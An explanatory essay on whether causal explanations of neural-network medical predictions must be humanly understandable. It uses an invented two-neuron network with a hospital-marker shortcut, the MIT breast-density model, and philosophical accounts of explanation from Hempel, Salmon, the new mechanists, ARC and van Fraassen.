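# Must a causal explanation of a neural network's medical prediction be understandable to humans?

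## What a neural network computes when it reads a scan, and what can be explained

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units that pass numbers to one another. A computer adjusts the numbers inside the network over thousands of worked examples until the network's outputs come close to the correct answers, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Hospitals use such networks to read medical images. The pixels of a scan go in as numbers, and a grade or a probability comes out.

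An engineer who has the network's files can list every multiplication and addition that led from a patient's scan to the output. Computer scientists still call these networks black boxes because people can't easily make sense of those calculations. Suppose the software rates a spot on a scan as probably cancerous, and a doctor asks why. The engineer can tell her which neurons were active and how strongly. That answer is correct, but it doesn't help her decide whether to order a biopsy.

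People disagree about what went wrong in such cases. One view is that the engineer did explain the output and the doctor merely failed to understand him. Another is that an answer explains nothing if its hearer cannot follow it. A third is that the doctor wanted a justification and the engineer could give her only causes. A fourth is that she should have asked how often the network is wrong, not about its internal workings. To choose between these views, we need to know what the engineer's list contains.

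### A network small enough to check by hand

A neuron in a neural network is a short formula. It multiplies each of several numbers by a *weight*, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum, very often replacing it with zero if it is negative. The result is the neuron's *activation* for that input, and a neuron is "active" when its activation is above zero. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the image, each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it, and the last one produces the answer. Training changes the weights. Afterwards they stay fixed, and only the activations vary from scan to scan.

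An invented network with two neurons can illustrate all of this, though it is far too crude for a clinic. Its three inputs are the brightness of a spot, the irregularity of the spot's edge, and a hospital's marker, which is a small label in the corner of the image. Brightness and irregularity are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and the marker counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. For a patient with a brightness of 0.8, an irregularity of 0.6 and a marker of 1, the calculation runs as follows.

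- Neuron A = max(0, brightness + 2 × irregularity − 1) = max(0, 0.8 + 1.2 − 1) = 1.0
- Neuron B = max(0, 1.5 × marker − 0.5 × brightness − 0.6) = max(0, 1.5 − 0.4 − 0.6) = 0.5
- Score = 2A + 3B − 2 = 2 + 1.5 − 2 = 1.5
- Probability of cancer = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) = 0.82

The last line uses the logistic function, which converts any score into a probability between 0 and 1, with a score of 0 becoming 0.50.

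These four lines are the whole calculation. To find out what difference each part made, one has to perform an *intervention*, which means setting an input or an activation to a chosen value, leaving everything else as it was, and recalculating whatever comes after it.

| Intervention | A | B | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Set B to 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
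| Set A to 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Set A and B to 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Remove the marker | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Both neurons helped to cause the output, and A mattered more, but it is slightly hard to say how much more. Switching off B lowers the probability by 0.32 and switching off A lowers it by 0.44, a total of 0.76, but switching off both lowers it by only 0.70. The contributions add up in the score but not in the probability, because the logistic function that converts one to the other is nonlinear. Brightness is also hard to summarize, because an extra 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score through A and subtracts 0.15 through B. The statement "the network reacts to bright spots" is true of this patient's output on balance, but it omits that these two effects largely cancel.

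The engineer's answer, "B was active," names a true cause, since the output changes when B changes, but it gives the doctor no reason for alarm because she doesn't know what B is. The formula shows that B is in effect a detector for the marker, the label in the corner of the image. Without the marker, the sum inside B is always negative, so B stays at 0 whatever the spot looks like. With the marker, B always lies between 0.4 and 0.9. In the table, removing the marker and switching off B both bring the probability to exactly 0.50, because the marker affects the output only through B.

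The doctor has good reason to worry once she learns this. A second patient might have a faint, smooth spot, with brightness 0.2 and irregularity 0.1. Neuron A stays at 0. If the image carries the marker, B is 0.8 and the network gives a probability of 0.60. Without the marker, the same image gets 0.12. The hospital's marker alone would then determine whether the patient goes home or probably has a needle biopsy.

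Training could produce such a neuron if the marker came from a cancer centre, where a larger share of the scanned patients had cancer. The marker would then predict cancer in the training data. A cue that is useful in the data but medically meaningless is called a *shortcut*, and real medical networks have learned shortcuts too.

### The breast-density network

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that a network's outputs remain explainable however complex the network becomes. Their main example is a system that grades the density of breast tissue on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), built by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Massachusetts General Hospital. It has the same kinds of parts as the invented network, but far more of them. The system uses a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network for classifying images. The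 first 17 layers are convolution layers, which apply small grids of weights at each of many positions across the image, so a pattern produces much the same response wherever it appears. The final layer combines the results into one number for each category, and the system assigns the image to the category with the highest probability.

Dense breast tissue is glandular and fibrous. On a mammogram it appears as thick white lines and solid white patches, whereas fatty tissue leaves much of the picture grey (MIT News, *Automated system identifies dense tissue, a risk factor for breast cancer*). Radiologists sort mammograms into four categories: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. The grade matters because dense tissue makes breast cancer more likely and can also hide a tumour on the image. *Artificial intelligence in mammographic phenotyping of breast cancer risk* (Gastounioti, Desai and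 colleagues, 2022) distinguishes these two effects. The network grades this risk factor and does not detect cancer, which may be present or absent at any grade.

In *Mammographic Breast Density Assessment Using Deep Learning*, Lehman, Yala and colleagues (2019) had 58,894 mammograms from 39,272 women. They trained the network on 41,479 of these and tested it on 8,677 others. The remaining 8,738 were presumably used for tuning during development, as is usual. Erasmus and colleagues give 8,977 for the test set, which looks like a typo.

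MIT News reports that the network's grade matched the radiologist's 77% of the time in the test and 90% in the clinic across the four categories, and 87% and 94% on the simpler division into dense and non-dense. Lehman and colleagues give the counts behind the 94% figure, with radiologists accepting 10,149 of 10,763 dense-or-not ratings. For the four categories, they report a kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches due to luck and equals 1 when two graders always agree. It was 0.67 in the test and 0.85 in the clinic.

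The clinic figures probably overstate how closely the network matches radiologists' independent judgments. The test images came from 2009 to 2011, and radiologists first read them without the network's ratings. In the clinic, MIT News explains, a radiologist saw the network's rating on opening a scan and could accept or reject it. A radiologist unsure between two neighbouring categories has little reason to overrule it. When five radiologists graded 500 of the test mammograms without seeing the network's ratings, the kappa between the network and their consensus was 0.78, higher than in the main test but lower than in the clinic.

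Later evidence supports this. *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density* (Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues, 2022) compared 85,124 mammograms from before and after two sites began using the network. The odds of a "dense" grade fell by 7% at one site and 19% at the other, but rose by 13% at a third site that never had the network. The sites weren't assigned at random, so other differences between them could have contributed, but the radiologists' own grades do seem to have changed once they could see the network's grades.

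Lehman pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, that the 6% of ratings that were rejected were not necessarily the network's errors, since grading density by eye is subjective. A study of 30 radiology facilities, summarised in *Mammographic Breast Density Model Using Semi-Supervised Learning Reduces Inter-/Intra-Reader Variability*, found that the share of mammograms rated as dense ranged from 6.3% to 84.5% among individual radiologists. A true measurement would require surgeons to remove the breast, as Gastounioti and colleagues note, so developers train networks on radiologists' opinions instead. This network was trained on the opinions of twelve radiologists at one hospital in Boston. Part of the reason it called a mammogram "heterogeneous" is therefore that those radiologists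 had called similar mammograms heterogeneous.

The invented network's inputs had names the doctor understands, such as "edge irregularity", and the weights show her at a glance which input drives which neuron. The density network instead receives pixels. A neuron in its ninth layer responds to combinations of activations in the eighth, which in turn depend on combinations in the seventh, and none of them has a label such as "hospital marker". In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the philosophical debate, Beisbart and Räz (2022) point out that scientists as well as doctors can know every parameter of a network and still not understand it, because they cannot easily match the activity of its neurons to anything they recognise in the data.

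### Three questions in one "why"

A doctor who asks "why?" may want to know why the network gave this output, why the patient has the disease, or why anyone should act on the output. An answer to one of these questions can be useless as an answer to another, and a fair amount of the disagreement about explanation in medicine seems to come from people answering different questions.

Inputs, weights and activations answer the question about the output, but that question can mean several things. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, treats an explanation, to a first approximation, as an answer to a why-question, and shows how much depends on the contrast the asker has in mind. "Why 0.82?" covers everything that led to the number. "Why 0.82 rather than 0.50?" is narrower, and for the invented network it has at least two good answers. The probability would have been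 0.50 without the marker, or with the marker and an edge irregularity of 0.225 instead of 0.6. A patient might ask the still narrower question of which small change to her scan would have altered the result. Somebody then has to decide what counts as small, because the arithmetic doesn't determine whether removing the marker is a smaller change than smoothing the edge of a spot.

Räz also separates the things one might want to explain: a single output, the general rule the network has learned, the training that produced the rule, the data, or the part of the world the data came from. The doctor who has found out about neuron B will soon want to move from the single output to the training, and ask why the network reacts to a hospital label at all. A list of activations can't answer that, because the answer depends on which patients went to which hospital.

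Why the patient has the disease is a question about her body, not about the network. In a general discussion of explanation, Erasmus and colleagues note that a mutation in the BRCA1 gene raises the probability of breast cancer, and that the fact that a patient carries it helps to explain why she has the disease. A cue inside a network doesn't explain this, even if it is a good cue. In the invented network, an irregular edge rightly raises the probability of cancer, but it didn't cause the cancer. The edge is irregular because the tumour is growing into the tissue around it. The network infers the disease from its effect on the image, as a doctor infers an illness from a symptom.

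According to Beisbart and Räz, we may learn from a model nobody understands that a tumour is cancerous without gaining any scientific understanding of tumours. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart (2025) explains why by restating a network's prediction as an argument: the inputs have certain values; the world is such that the network's function takes true inputs to true outputs; therefore the output is true. This argument may be sound, but to explain the predicted fact it would also need something like a law of nature or a description of the causes at work. Someone who has only trained the network and found it accurate cannot tell whether the argument contains anything of that kind. Beisbart allows that it might, though we can be sure that it does not in the case of the hospital marker.

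Deciding whether to act on a prediction takes information that is not in the network's activations. Suppose the network gives a score of 0.82 and the doctor considers a biopsy. She needs to know how often patients with such a score turn out to have cancer, how a biopsy could harm those without it, how a missed tumour could harm those with it, and what this patient wants. Beisbart and Räz suspect that people who claim a right to an explanation of an automated decision mostly want reasons of this kind, which justify the decision, and have little interest in a scientific account of how it came about.

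They add that one cannot give those reasons without explaining the decision to some extent, and the invented network supports this. The doctor's case for a biopsy rested partly on the 0.82. When she learns that the marker accounts for much of that score, that part of her case weakens, so a fact about causes has changed what she ought to do. But she has no particular reason to take the 0.50 that remains after removing the marker as the patient's chance of cancer. It is the output this network would have given for a different image, and training never fitted the remaining weights to make the prediction alone.

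### Explanation, understanding and reason

A *causal explanation* of an output states what produced it, and changing those things would change the output. "Neuron B was active" and "the image carried the hospital's marker" both meet this definition. "The patient's name begins with K" does not, even if every patient with a high score so far has had a name beginning with K, because changing the name would not change the output.

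Beisbart judges understanding by what a person can do, rather than by the feeling of having understood, which is a notoriously bad guide. He draws on a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why something happened can follow another person's explanation of it and put it in her own words. She can infer the outcome from the explanation and say what would have happened had the facts been slightly different. She can also work back from the outcome, or a slightly different one, to its explanation. Beyond these abilities, Beisbart requires that the explanation be at least roughly correct and that she have some justification for accepting it.

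If the doctor is told only that neuron B was active in the two-neuron network, she cannot say what the network would predict for the same spot on an image from another hospital, one without the marker. If she is also told that B responds to the marker and raises the predicted probability of cancer, she can say that the probability would be lower. An engineer who had the network's formulas could have answered after hearing only that B was active. He and the doctor heard the same explanation, so the difference must lie in what each of them already knew.

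An explanation can therefore fail its audience in more than one way. "B was active" is *faithful*, meaning that it matches how the network computed its output, but it is not *intelligible* to a doctor, who can neither follow it nor use it. If software instead reported "The spot is bright and has an irregular edge," any doctor could follow it. But it would be a badly incomplete explanation of why the network's output was 0.82, because it leaves out the marker, and the doctor would trust the number more than she should. This second failure seems more dangerous because she would think the explanation was a good one.

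Philosophers disagree about whether calling a network "explainable" implies that people can understand the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues call a network explainable whether or not anyone understands the explanation, and use "interpretability" for the possibility of turning that explanation into a more understandable one. Beisbart and Räz find this distinction "rather stipulative" because computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, which would be odd if every network already were. They would treat the two terms as equivalent and define both in terms of understanding. Whoever is right about the word, the engineer and the doctor can do different things with the same true statement, and any account of explanation has to allow for that.

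Finally, a *reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not it caused the decision. In the invented case, the irregular edge is both a cause and a reason, because it pushed the output up and supports a biopsy. The marker also pushed the output up, but it does not support a biopsy. If the doctor felt a hard lump when she examined the patient, she has a strong reason for the biopsy that played no part in the network's calculation.

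## The view that an explanation need not be understood by anyone

The engineer who told the doctor that neuron B was active may have explained the output perfectly well, even though the doctor could do nothing with the answer. Erasmus and colleagues take this view. They argue against the common belief that a neural network becomes harder to explain as it becomes more accurate. Difficult medical tasks need complicated networks. If nobody can explain those networks, and nobody can tell whether to trust a system without an explanation, then nobody can tell whether to trust the most accurate systems. This consequence of the belief seems backwards, since accuracy ought to count in favour of trusting a system.

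Erasmus and colleagues think it is a mistake to claim that complicated networks lack explanations. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about what a scientific explanation is, and Erasmus and colleagues consider the four accounts that have received the most attention. They argue that networks are explainable under all four, however complex the networks are. They say that as networks grow, people lose their understanding of the explanation.

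### Four accounts of explanation, applied to one mammogram

Suppose the density network grades a woman's mammogram as "heterogeneous", and someone asks for an explanation.

In 1948 Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises. At least one premise must be a law of nature, or something like a law, and the deduction must fail without it. For example, we can deduce that a steel ball will move across a table from the law that magnets attract iron and the fact that someone has put a magnet nearby. For the mammogram, the premises are the value of every pixel, the layout of the network, all its weights, and the rule that an image goes into the category with the highest probability. The network's output, "heterogeneous", then follows by arithmetic. It is debatable whether the weights of a single network are anything like a law. They determine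 what the network would output for any other image, which is much of what one wants from a law, but its developers could change them by retraining it.

Hempel later added a statistical account for events that the premises only make probable. In this account, an explanation cites a statistical law and facts about the case, and it succeeds if together they raise the probability of the event. Erasmus and colleagues use this account to explain the network's accuracy. Details of the training serve as the law, the collection of mammograms supplies the facts, and together they make it probable that the network will agree with a radiologist. This may explain why the grade is likely to be right by a radiologist's standards, but not why it was "heterogeneous" rather than "dense". The four accounts therefore do not all explain the same thing.

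Wesley Salmon (1984) held that explaining an event means showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. A *causal process*, such as a sound wave, travels continuously through space and time and can carry a mark. In a *causal interaction*, two processes meet and change each other, as when noise cancellation makes a sound wave meet its mirror image. In the density network, Erasmus and colleagues count the input of the image and the convolutions as processes, and the signals between neurons as interactions. This doesn't quite fit Salmon's account, because he had physical things in mind and a convolution is arithmetic. The electrical currents in the hospital's computer would fit better. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, deals with a similar difficulty by assuming that neurons are mathematical abstractions of components that ultimately belong to the hardware.

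The most recent account comes from philosophers known as the new mechanists, among them Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. They hold that explaining something means describing, without gaps, the parts and activities that regularly produce it, from a starting condition to a finishing condition. This is how biology textbooks explain protein production in cells. For the mammogram, the starting condition is the image together with the trained weights, and the finishing condition is the prediction "heterogeneous". Small grids of weights pass over the image, neurons replace negative sums with zero, later layers combine the results, and the last layer turns them into four probabilities.

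A mechanist has to choose a level of detail, and could treat the whole network as a single part or go down to the circuits on the chip. Erasmus and colleagues stop at neurons and layers. Scientists normally stop explaining at parts that their field finds unproblematic, and nothing so far suggests that the grade depends on peculiarities of the chip. Of the four accounts, the mechanistic one seems to suit a network best.

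### The indefeasibility thesis

Erasmus and colleagues claim that adding complexity to an explanation doesn't make the phenomenon any less explainable. They call this the *indefeasibility thesis*. In their view, complexity can make an explanation worse, even bad, but the result is still an explanation.

The thesis is easiest to defend when the explanation is a deduction. If someone replaces a law with a hundred narrower laws that jointly imply it, whatever followed before still follows. The arithmetic is as valid for a ResNet-18, with roughly eleven million weights and constants, as for the two-neuron network, which has nine. Even irrelevant premises don't make a deduction invalid. An explanation of why salt dissolves in water is silly if it adds a premise about "hexed" salt, but the conclusion still follows. If the law is changed to "only hexed salt dissolves," the explanation does fail,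 but because the law is false.

The two causal accounts give much the same result. Extra processes or parts make the description longer, but the authors write that "complex mechanisms are mechanisms no less." They consider whether a system could be so tangled that nobody can separate the contributions of its parts, which is a real worry in biology. The two-neuron network has a small version of this problem, since the separate effects of A and B on the probability don't add up to their joint effect, but the formulas account for the discrepancy exactly. Engineers have the formulas for the density network too, but biologists have nothing comparable for a cell.

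The statistical account is weaker. Suppose that, given how developers trained the network, a grade has a 77% chance of matching the radiologist's. Adding that this mammogram came from a type of machine missing from the training data lowers the chance to 40% (an invented figure). Erasmus and colleagues say that such an explanation becomes less successful but remains an explanation. That is hard to reconcile with their own summary of Hempel, on which facts that lower the probability of an event cannot explain it. The thesis probably survives, because a single short fact lowered the probability and would have done so however simple the rest of the explanation was.

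Another worry is that Erasmus and colleagues might have picked accounts of explanation that favour their conclusion. Prasetya (2022) considers a fifth, the unificationist account, and argues that networks are not explainable on it. Unificationists hold that we explain things by deriving many different phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Using few patterns is therefore part of what makes something an explanation, so complexity could count against it directly. Erasmus and colleagues claim only that networks are explainable "in one sense", and they allow different accounts for different purposes, so a fifth account on which networks fail doesn't refute them. But it does weaken the suggestion that philosophy of science in general supports their conclusion.

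They also do not adopt James Woodward's account, on which an explanation shows what would change if someone intervened. This is roughly the test that exposed neuron B, and an engineer can apply it to a network of any size. They object that Woodward also wants explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying", because they think an unsatisfying explanation is still an explanation.

### Understanding and interpretation

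Erasmus and colleagues rely on two claims about understanding that they find in most of the recent literature. To understand something, a person must have an explanation of it, and she must also meet a further condition that doesn't depend on the explanation alone. Philosophers disagree about this condition. Henk de Regt's test, for instance, is whether a scientist can recognise roughly what follows from a theory without doing exact calculations.

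De Regt's test is harder to pass for larger networks. A doctor who knows what neuron B responds to can pass it for the two-neuron network, but nobody can look through eleven million weights and see roughly which grade a mammogram will get. Understanding also varies from person to person, as it did between the engineer and the doctor.

Erasmus and colleagues conclude that one can explain things that one doesn't understand. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a philosopher who thinks an explanation must suit its audience can accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. Erasmus and colleagues reply that such a philosopher merely adds conditions to the structure they describe.

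If an explanation exists but people don't understand it, somebody has to improve it. They call this *interpretation*, "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable." Interpretation produces a new explanation from an old one, and a network is interpretable if someone can do this for it. They classify interpretations by how much of the old explanation changes, how many cases the new one covers, and how closely the two match.

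The two-neuron network can serve as an example here as well. Each neuron is either active or inactive, and B is active exactly when the image carries the marker, so one can rewrite the formulas for the score as four cases:

| Hospital's marker | Neuron A | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Inactive | −2 |
| Absent | Active | 2 × brightness + 4 × irregularity − 4 |
| Present | Inactive | 0.7 − 1.5 × brightness |
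| Present | Active | 0.5 × brightness + 4 × irregularity − 1.3 |

The table is a *partial* interpretation, because it explains the same scores as before in a different way. A shorter proof of the same conclusion from the same premises would also be partial. A *total* interpretation changes every part of the explanation, including the thing explained. Erasmus and colleagues imagine an explanation of why some variable *v* matters to the grading of breast tissue. An investigator discovers that *v* stands for tissue that looks white on the X-ray and replaces *v* throughout, so the explanation is now about white tissue. Going further and replacing "white" with "dense" would need a justification, because tumours can also look white.

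An interpretation is *local*, rather than *global*, if it explains only some of the cases that the original explanation covered. Newton's law of gravitation covers the attraction between any two bodies, so a version restricted to the Earth and one other body is local. Software such as LIME produces local interpretations of a network by fitting a simple formula to its outputs for inputs near a chosen one. For a mammogram, a local interpretation might pick out the pixels that contributed most to the network's grading it as dense.

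The bottom row of the table is an exact local explanation of the first patient's score (0.4 + 2.4 − 1.3 = 1.5). It is also misleading, because it doesn't mention the marker. Every image in that row carries the marker, so the marker's effect is included in the constant and the altered weight on brightness. A doctor who saw only this row would conclude that the network had looked only at the spot. To discover the shortcut, she would need a more global explanation that also covers images without the marker. If she compared the bottom row with the one that begins "Absent, Active", she would find that the same spot scores 0 when the marker is missing.

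An *approximate* interpretation replaces the network with something simpler whose outputs are close to the network's, as measured, for example, by the squared difference between them. In *distillation*, researchers run the network on many inputs and train a decision tree, a branching series of questions, to give the same answers. Small trees are fairly easy to read, but according to Erasmus and colleagues, trees distilled from useful networks tend to be very large. Cutting them down makes them less accurate.

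An *isomorphic* interpretation keeps the structure and changes the presentation, much as a translation puts the same meaning into a language the reader knows. The table is isomorphic to the formulas, and some readers will find it easier to understand. It would lose this advantage as the network grew, because at worst each additional neuron doubles the number of rows, and fifty neurons could require more than a quadrillion.

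Erasmus and colleagues suggest that a decision tree that approximates a network closely enough is, in a way, isomorphic to it. But even a tree that predicts the network's outputs perfectly may reach them by different steps, in which case it isn't faithful to how the network computes them.

### Craver's stronger view

Craver defends a more extreme version of the idea that explanations don't depend on an audience. He thinks explanations are the physical things that produce a phenomenon, and that descriptions or diagrams only represent them. An explanation in this sense can't be right or wrong, or good or bad. The explanation of the mammogram's grade would be the running network, even if no one had ever described it.

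This view would prove the indefeasibility thesis immediately, since every network would automatically have an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reject it because it makes the thesis irrelevant. People who call for explainable AI already have the network and are asking for an account of it. Erasmus and colleagues are therefore concerned with what Craver calls "explanatory texts", the explanations that scientists actually give. They still agree with him that an explanation must map accurately onto the world but need not please or enlighten anyone.

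Some researchers who study the insides of neural networks hold a view similar to Craver's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations, and they include "ontic", the philosophers' term for Craver's conception, in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. But they also expect researchers to extract and understand these explanations, and an extracted explanation is again a text.

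### Explanations for a computer to read

An explanation that no person understands might still be useful if a computer could use it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on the safety of advanced AI, is trying to develop explanations of this kind. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) treated finding an explanation that humans can understand as a much more demanding goal than finding any explanation at all. It suggested that explaining even a simple regularity in a language model with 175 billion parameters might take another 175 billion parameters.

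ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a plan in which researchers would write the explanation in a formal language. The explanation could be as large and as incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm would use it to estimate, for example, how often the network produces a certain kind of output. ARC calls this "algorithmic understanding", although no person needs to understand the explanation.

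ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines a *heuristic explanation* as a best guess that assumes there is no structure except what someone has pointed out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but nobody has found a pattern in the digits either, so the best guess is one in ten. If someone later finds a pattern, the guess changes. ARC prefers such guesses to proofs because a proof about a large network would have to allow for every possible interaction between its parts, including those that don't matter.

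ARC scores explanations with a method called *surprise accounting*. The method adds how surprising the explanation itself is, meaning how many things in it had to work out by luck, to how surprising the behaviour remains given the explanation. The unit is the bit, the surprise of correctly calling one coin toss. A lower total means a better explanation.

The worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each either true or false. Its AND gates output "true" if both inputs are true, its OR gates output "true" if at least one input is true, and its NOT gates reverse their input. The circuit looks random but outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

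| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is equally likely to be "true" or "false", so each "true" carries 1 bit of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three times out of four, so knowing about the final gate reduces that surprise to 0.415 bits. The last row explains the behaviour completely, because the patterns together mean that the bottom half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of the final gate's inputs is always "true".

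This calculation doesn't depend on whether anyone can understand the explanation. A million-page explanation would rank above a short one if its total were lower. But the scoring is less objective than its decimals make it look, and ARC calls it an informal framework with many missing details.

ARC has since adopted a more practical test. An explanation is good enough if an algorithm that has it can estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs for the same length of time would. To prevent the answer from simply being written into the explanation, ARC requires the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. The algorithm must also base its estimate on the network's structure. If a hundred inputs all give the same output, it may not extrapolate that result to the rest.

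The aim is to estimate the risk of failures too rare to turn up in tests. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Random testing would need about 10^18 trials to estimate the risk, but someone who knew the conditions could test each separately, with about three million trials in total. ARC hopes to track how structure forms during training, use it to estimate the chance of catastrophic behaviour, and then train the network to reduce that estimate. It also hopes to detect outputs that look good but come from the wrong mechanism. Such detection might not help with the hospital's marker, because reacting to the marker was part of how the two-neuron network did well in training and might therefore look normal.

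Existing results are still far from medical use. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) demonstrates a method that beats random sampling, but on untrained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* provides trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as hard test cases for researchers seeking a full explanation. An ARC researcher admitted in 2026 that they did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to use structure found in a network.

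### Does printing the weights explain every network?

Erasmus and colleagues anticipate the objection that their thesis admits too many bad explanations. Anyone with the density network's files could print the weights, the pixel values and the rule for choosing a category, and claim to have explained the grade. They could do the same for every other network.

Defenders of this view reply that science has always produced poor explanations and then improved them, and that people need an explanation before they can assess it. This reply has some merit. It would have been harder to work out what B was for without the formulas of the two-neuron network. A hospital also doesn't have the printout if its supplier keeps the weights secret, even if the supplier provides a clear brochure.

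But Erasmus and colleagues' complaint against Craver also applies to their own view. His view makes a network explainable as soon as it exists, and theirs adds only that someone must have the files. If people who call for explainable AI aren't asking for the network itself, they presumably aren't asking for a printout of its files either. Erasmus and colleagues would say that these people should demand *interpretability*, meaning explanations converted into a form that particular users can understand. That seems right, but the indefeasibility thesis guarantees only the printout. Whether anyone can convert it into such a form depends on whether a shorter account exists.

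Other mechanists require more of an explanation. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that taking a system apart piece by piece doesn't show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires this functional understanding. A printout lists the parts and their connections, but not what each part is for.

Surprise accounting also gives a printout less credit, even though it ignores human readers. In the circuit example, the whole diagram was visible from the start, but the total stayed at 256 bits until someone pointed out a pattern. ARC accepts that if a network has merely memorised its answers, a table of those answers may be the best explanation. It also points out that some weights may have no explanation except that training tuned them to an average in the data, which in the density network could be an average of twelve radiologists' habits.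 However, surprise accounting is a standard for explaining a general pattern of behaviour, and the arithmetic leaves nothing unexplained about the grade of one mammogram.

A computer might not be able to use the printout either. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient method could learn more from its code than from running it. Because of this possibility, ARC wants to watch networks during training instead of examining only the finished weights. Nobody has suggested that the density network is scrambled this way. But if it were, the printout would still entail every grade, and Erasmus and colleagues would have to call it an explanation.

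## The view that an explanation must make someone understand

Many philosophers would not call that printout an explanation, because they think of explaining as something people do for one another. In their view, an engineer who reads out a list of activations has not explained anything to a doctor who can't use it.

A story from Bas van Fraassen supports this view. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is true and names a cause, but the son is being cheeky, because his father wanted to hear something like "we're expecting company." If they had been rewiring the house and the father had feared a short circuit, he would have welcomed the same reply. Similarly, the engineer who tells the doctor that neuron B was active means well but doesn't tell the doctor what the doctor wanted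 to know, though the same answer might help a colleague looking for a fault in the network.

### Why this rather than that?

Van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) argues that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. The wording of such a question rarely settles what the asker wants to know. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it and not Eve, why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back. "Because he was hungry" answers only the last of these. Van Fraassen calls the alternatives the *contrast class*. The asker also wants a certain kind of answer, perhaps a cause or perhaps a purpose, which he calls the *relevance relation*. A good answer is true, favours what happened over the alternatives, and does this better than other answers would.

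Suppose the doctor asks why the two-neuron network predicted cancer rather than a benign cyst. A cyst is a sac of fluid, usually harmless, that tends to have a smooth edge. The network gave the first patient, who had an edge irregularity of 0.6 and the hospital's marker on her image, a cancer probability of 0.82. The right answer depends on what the doctor is comparing her with.

| Comparison | Probability | What makes the difference |
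|---|---|---|
| A cyst at the same hospital (brightness 0.8, irregularity 0.1, marker) | 0.38 | The edge |
| The same cyst at a hospital without the marker | 0.12 | The edge and the marker |
| The patient's own spot without the marker | 0.50 | The marker |

If the doctor means a cyst at her own hospital, "B was active" doesn't answer her question, because B is 0.5 for both patients.

Van Fraassen discusses a medical case with the same structure. Paresis is a late complication of syphilis that only some untreated patients develop. If a mother asks why her eldest son, of all her sons, has paresis, we can answer that he had untreated syphilis. But if everyone at his country club has had untreated syphilis, and someone asks why he, of all the members, has paresis, we have no answer. Similarly, the marker distinguishes the first patient from patients elsewhere but not from the others at her own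 hospital.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to fit explanations to the questions people ask. A doctor who only compares patients at her own hospital will keep getting explanations about edges. They will be true, relevant and easy to follow, but she will never discover the shortcut. To find it, she would have to ask about images from another hospital, and she may have no reason to think of that.

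The engineer's files also contain the answer to that question, but van Fraassen would still not call them an explanation. He imagines an omniscient being who has all the information needed to answer any why-question. The engineer has nearly all of this information for a single network. Van Fraassen says that such information is not in itself an explanation, just as a person is a neighbour only in relation to someone else.

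Van Fraassen also borrows an example from Norwood Russell Hanson about a fatal road accident. A physician gives the cause of death as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner as tall shrubbery at the corner. Van Fraassen says that one can't simply combine these answers, because the planner imagines the road without the shrubbery but with the same bad brakes, while the carriage-builder imagines good brakes with the shrubbery still there. This argument is less convincing for a neural network, because an engineer can change the image, change a neuron, and change both together, then put all the results in one table, although somebody still has to decide which results to show the doctor.

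Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation. Someone could invent a relation of "astral influence" and use it to explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can reply that modern science recognises no such relation. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that this reply is little help when scientists agree that a model is true but disagree about whether it explains something. People who work on explaining networks have such disagreements. They might agree on which pixels of a mammogram most affected its grade, but disagree about whether a map of those pixels explains the grade.

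Van Fraassen thinks that even the direction of an explanation can depend on context. Normally the height of a tower explains the length of its shadow. In a story he wrote to make this point, a man builds a tower tall enough for its shadow to cover a particular terrace, so the shadow seems to explain the height. Critics reply that the man's wish for the shadow explains the height, not the shadow itself. The same reply works for the invented network. B's activity explains the high output, and high outputs for marked images during training help explain why B responds to the marker. Those training outputs came earlier and were for other images, so no output explains its own cause.

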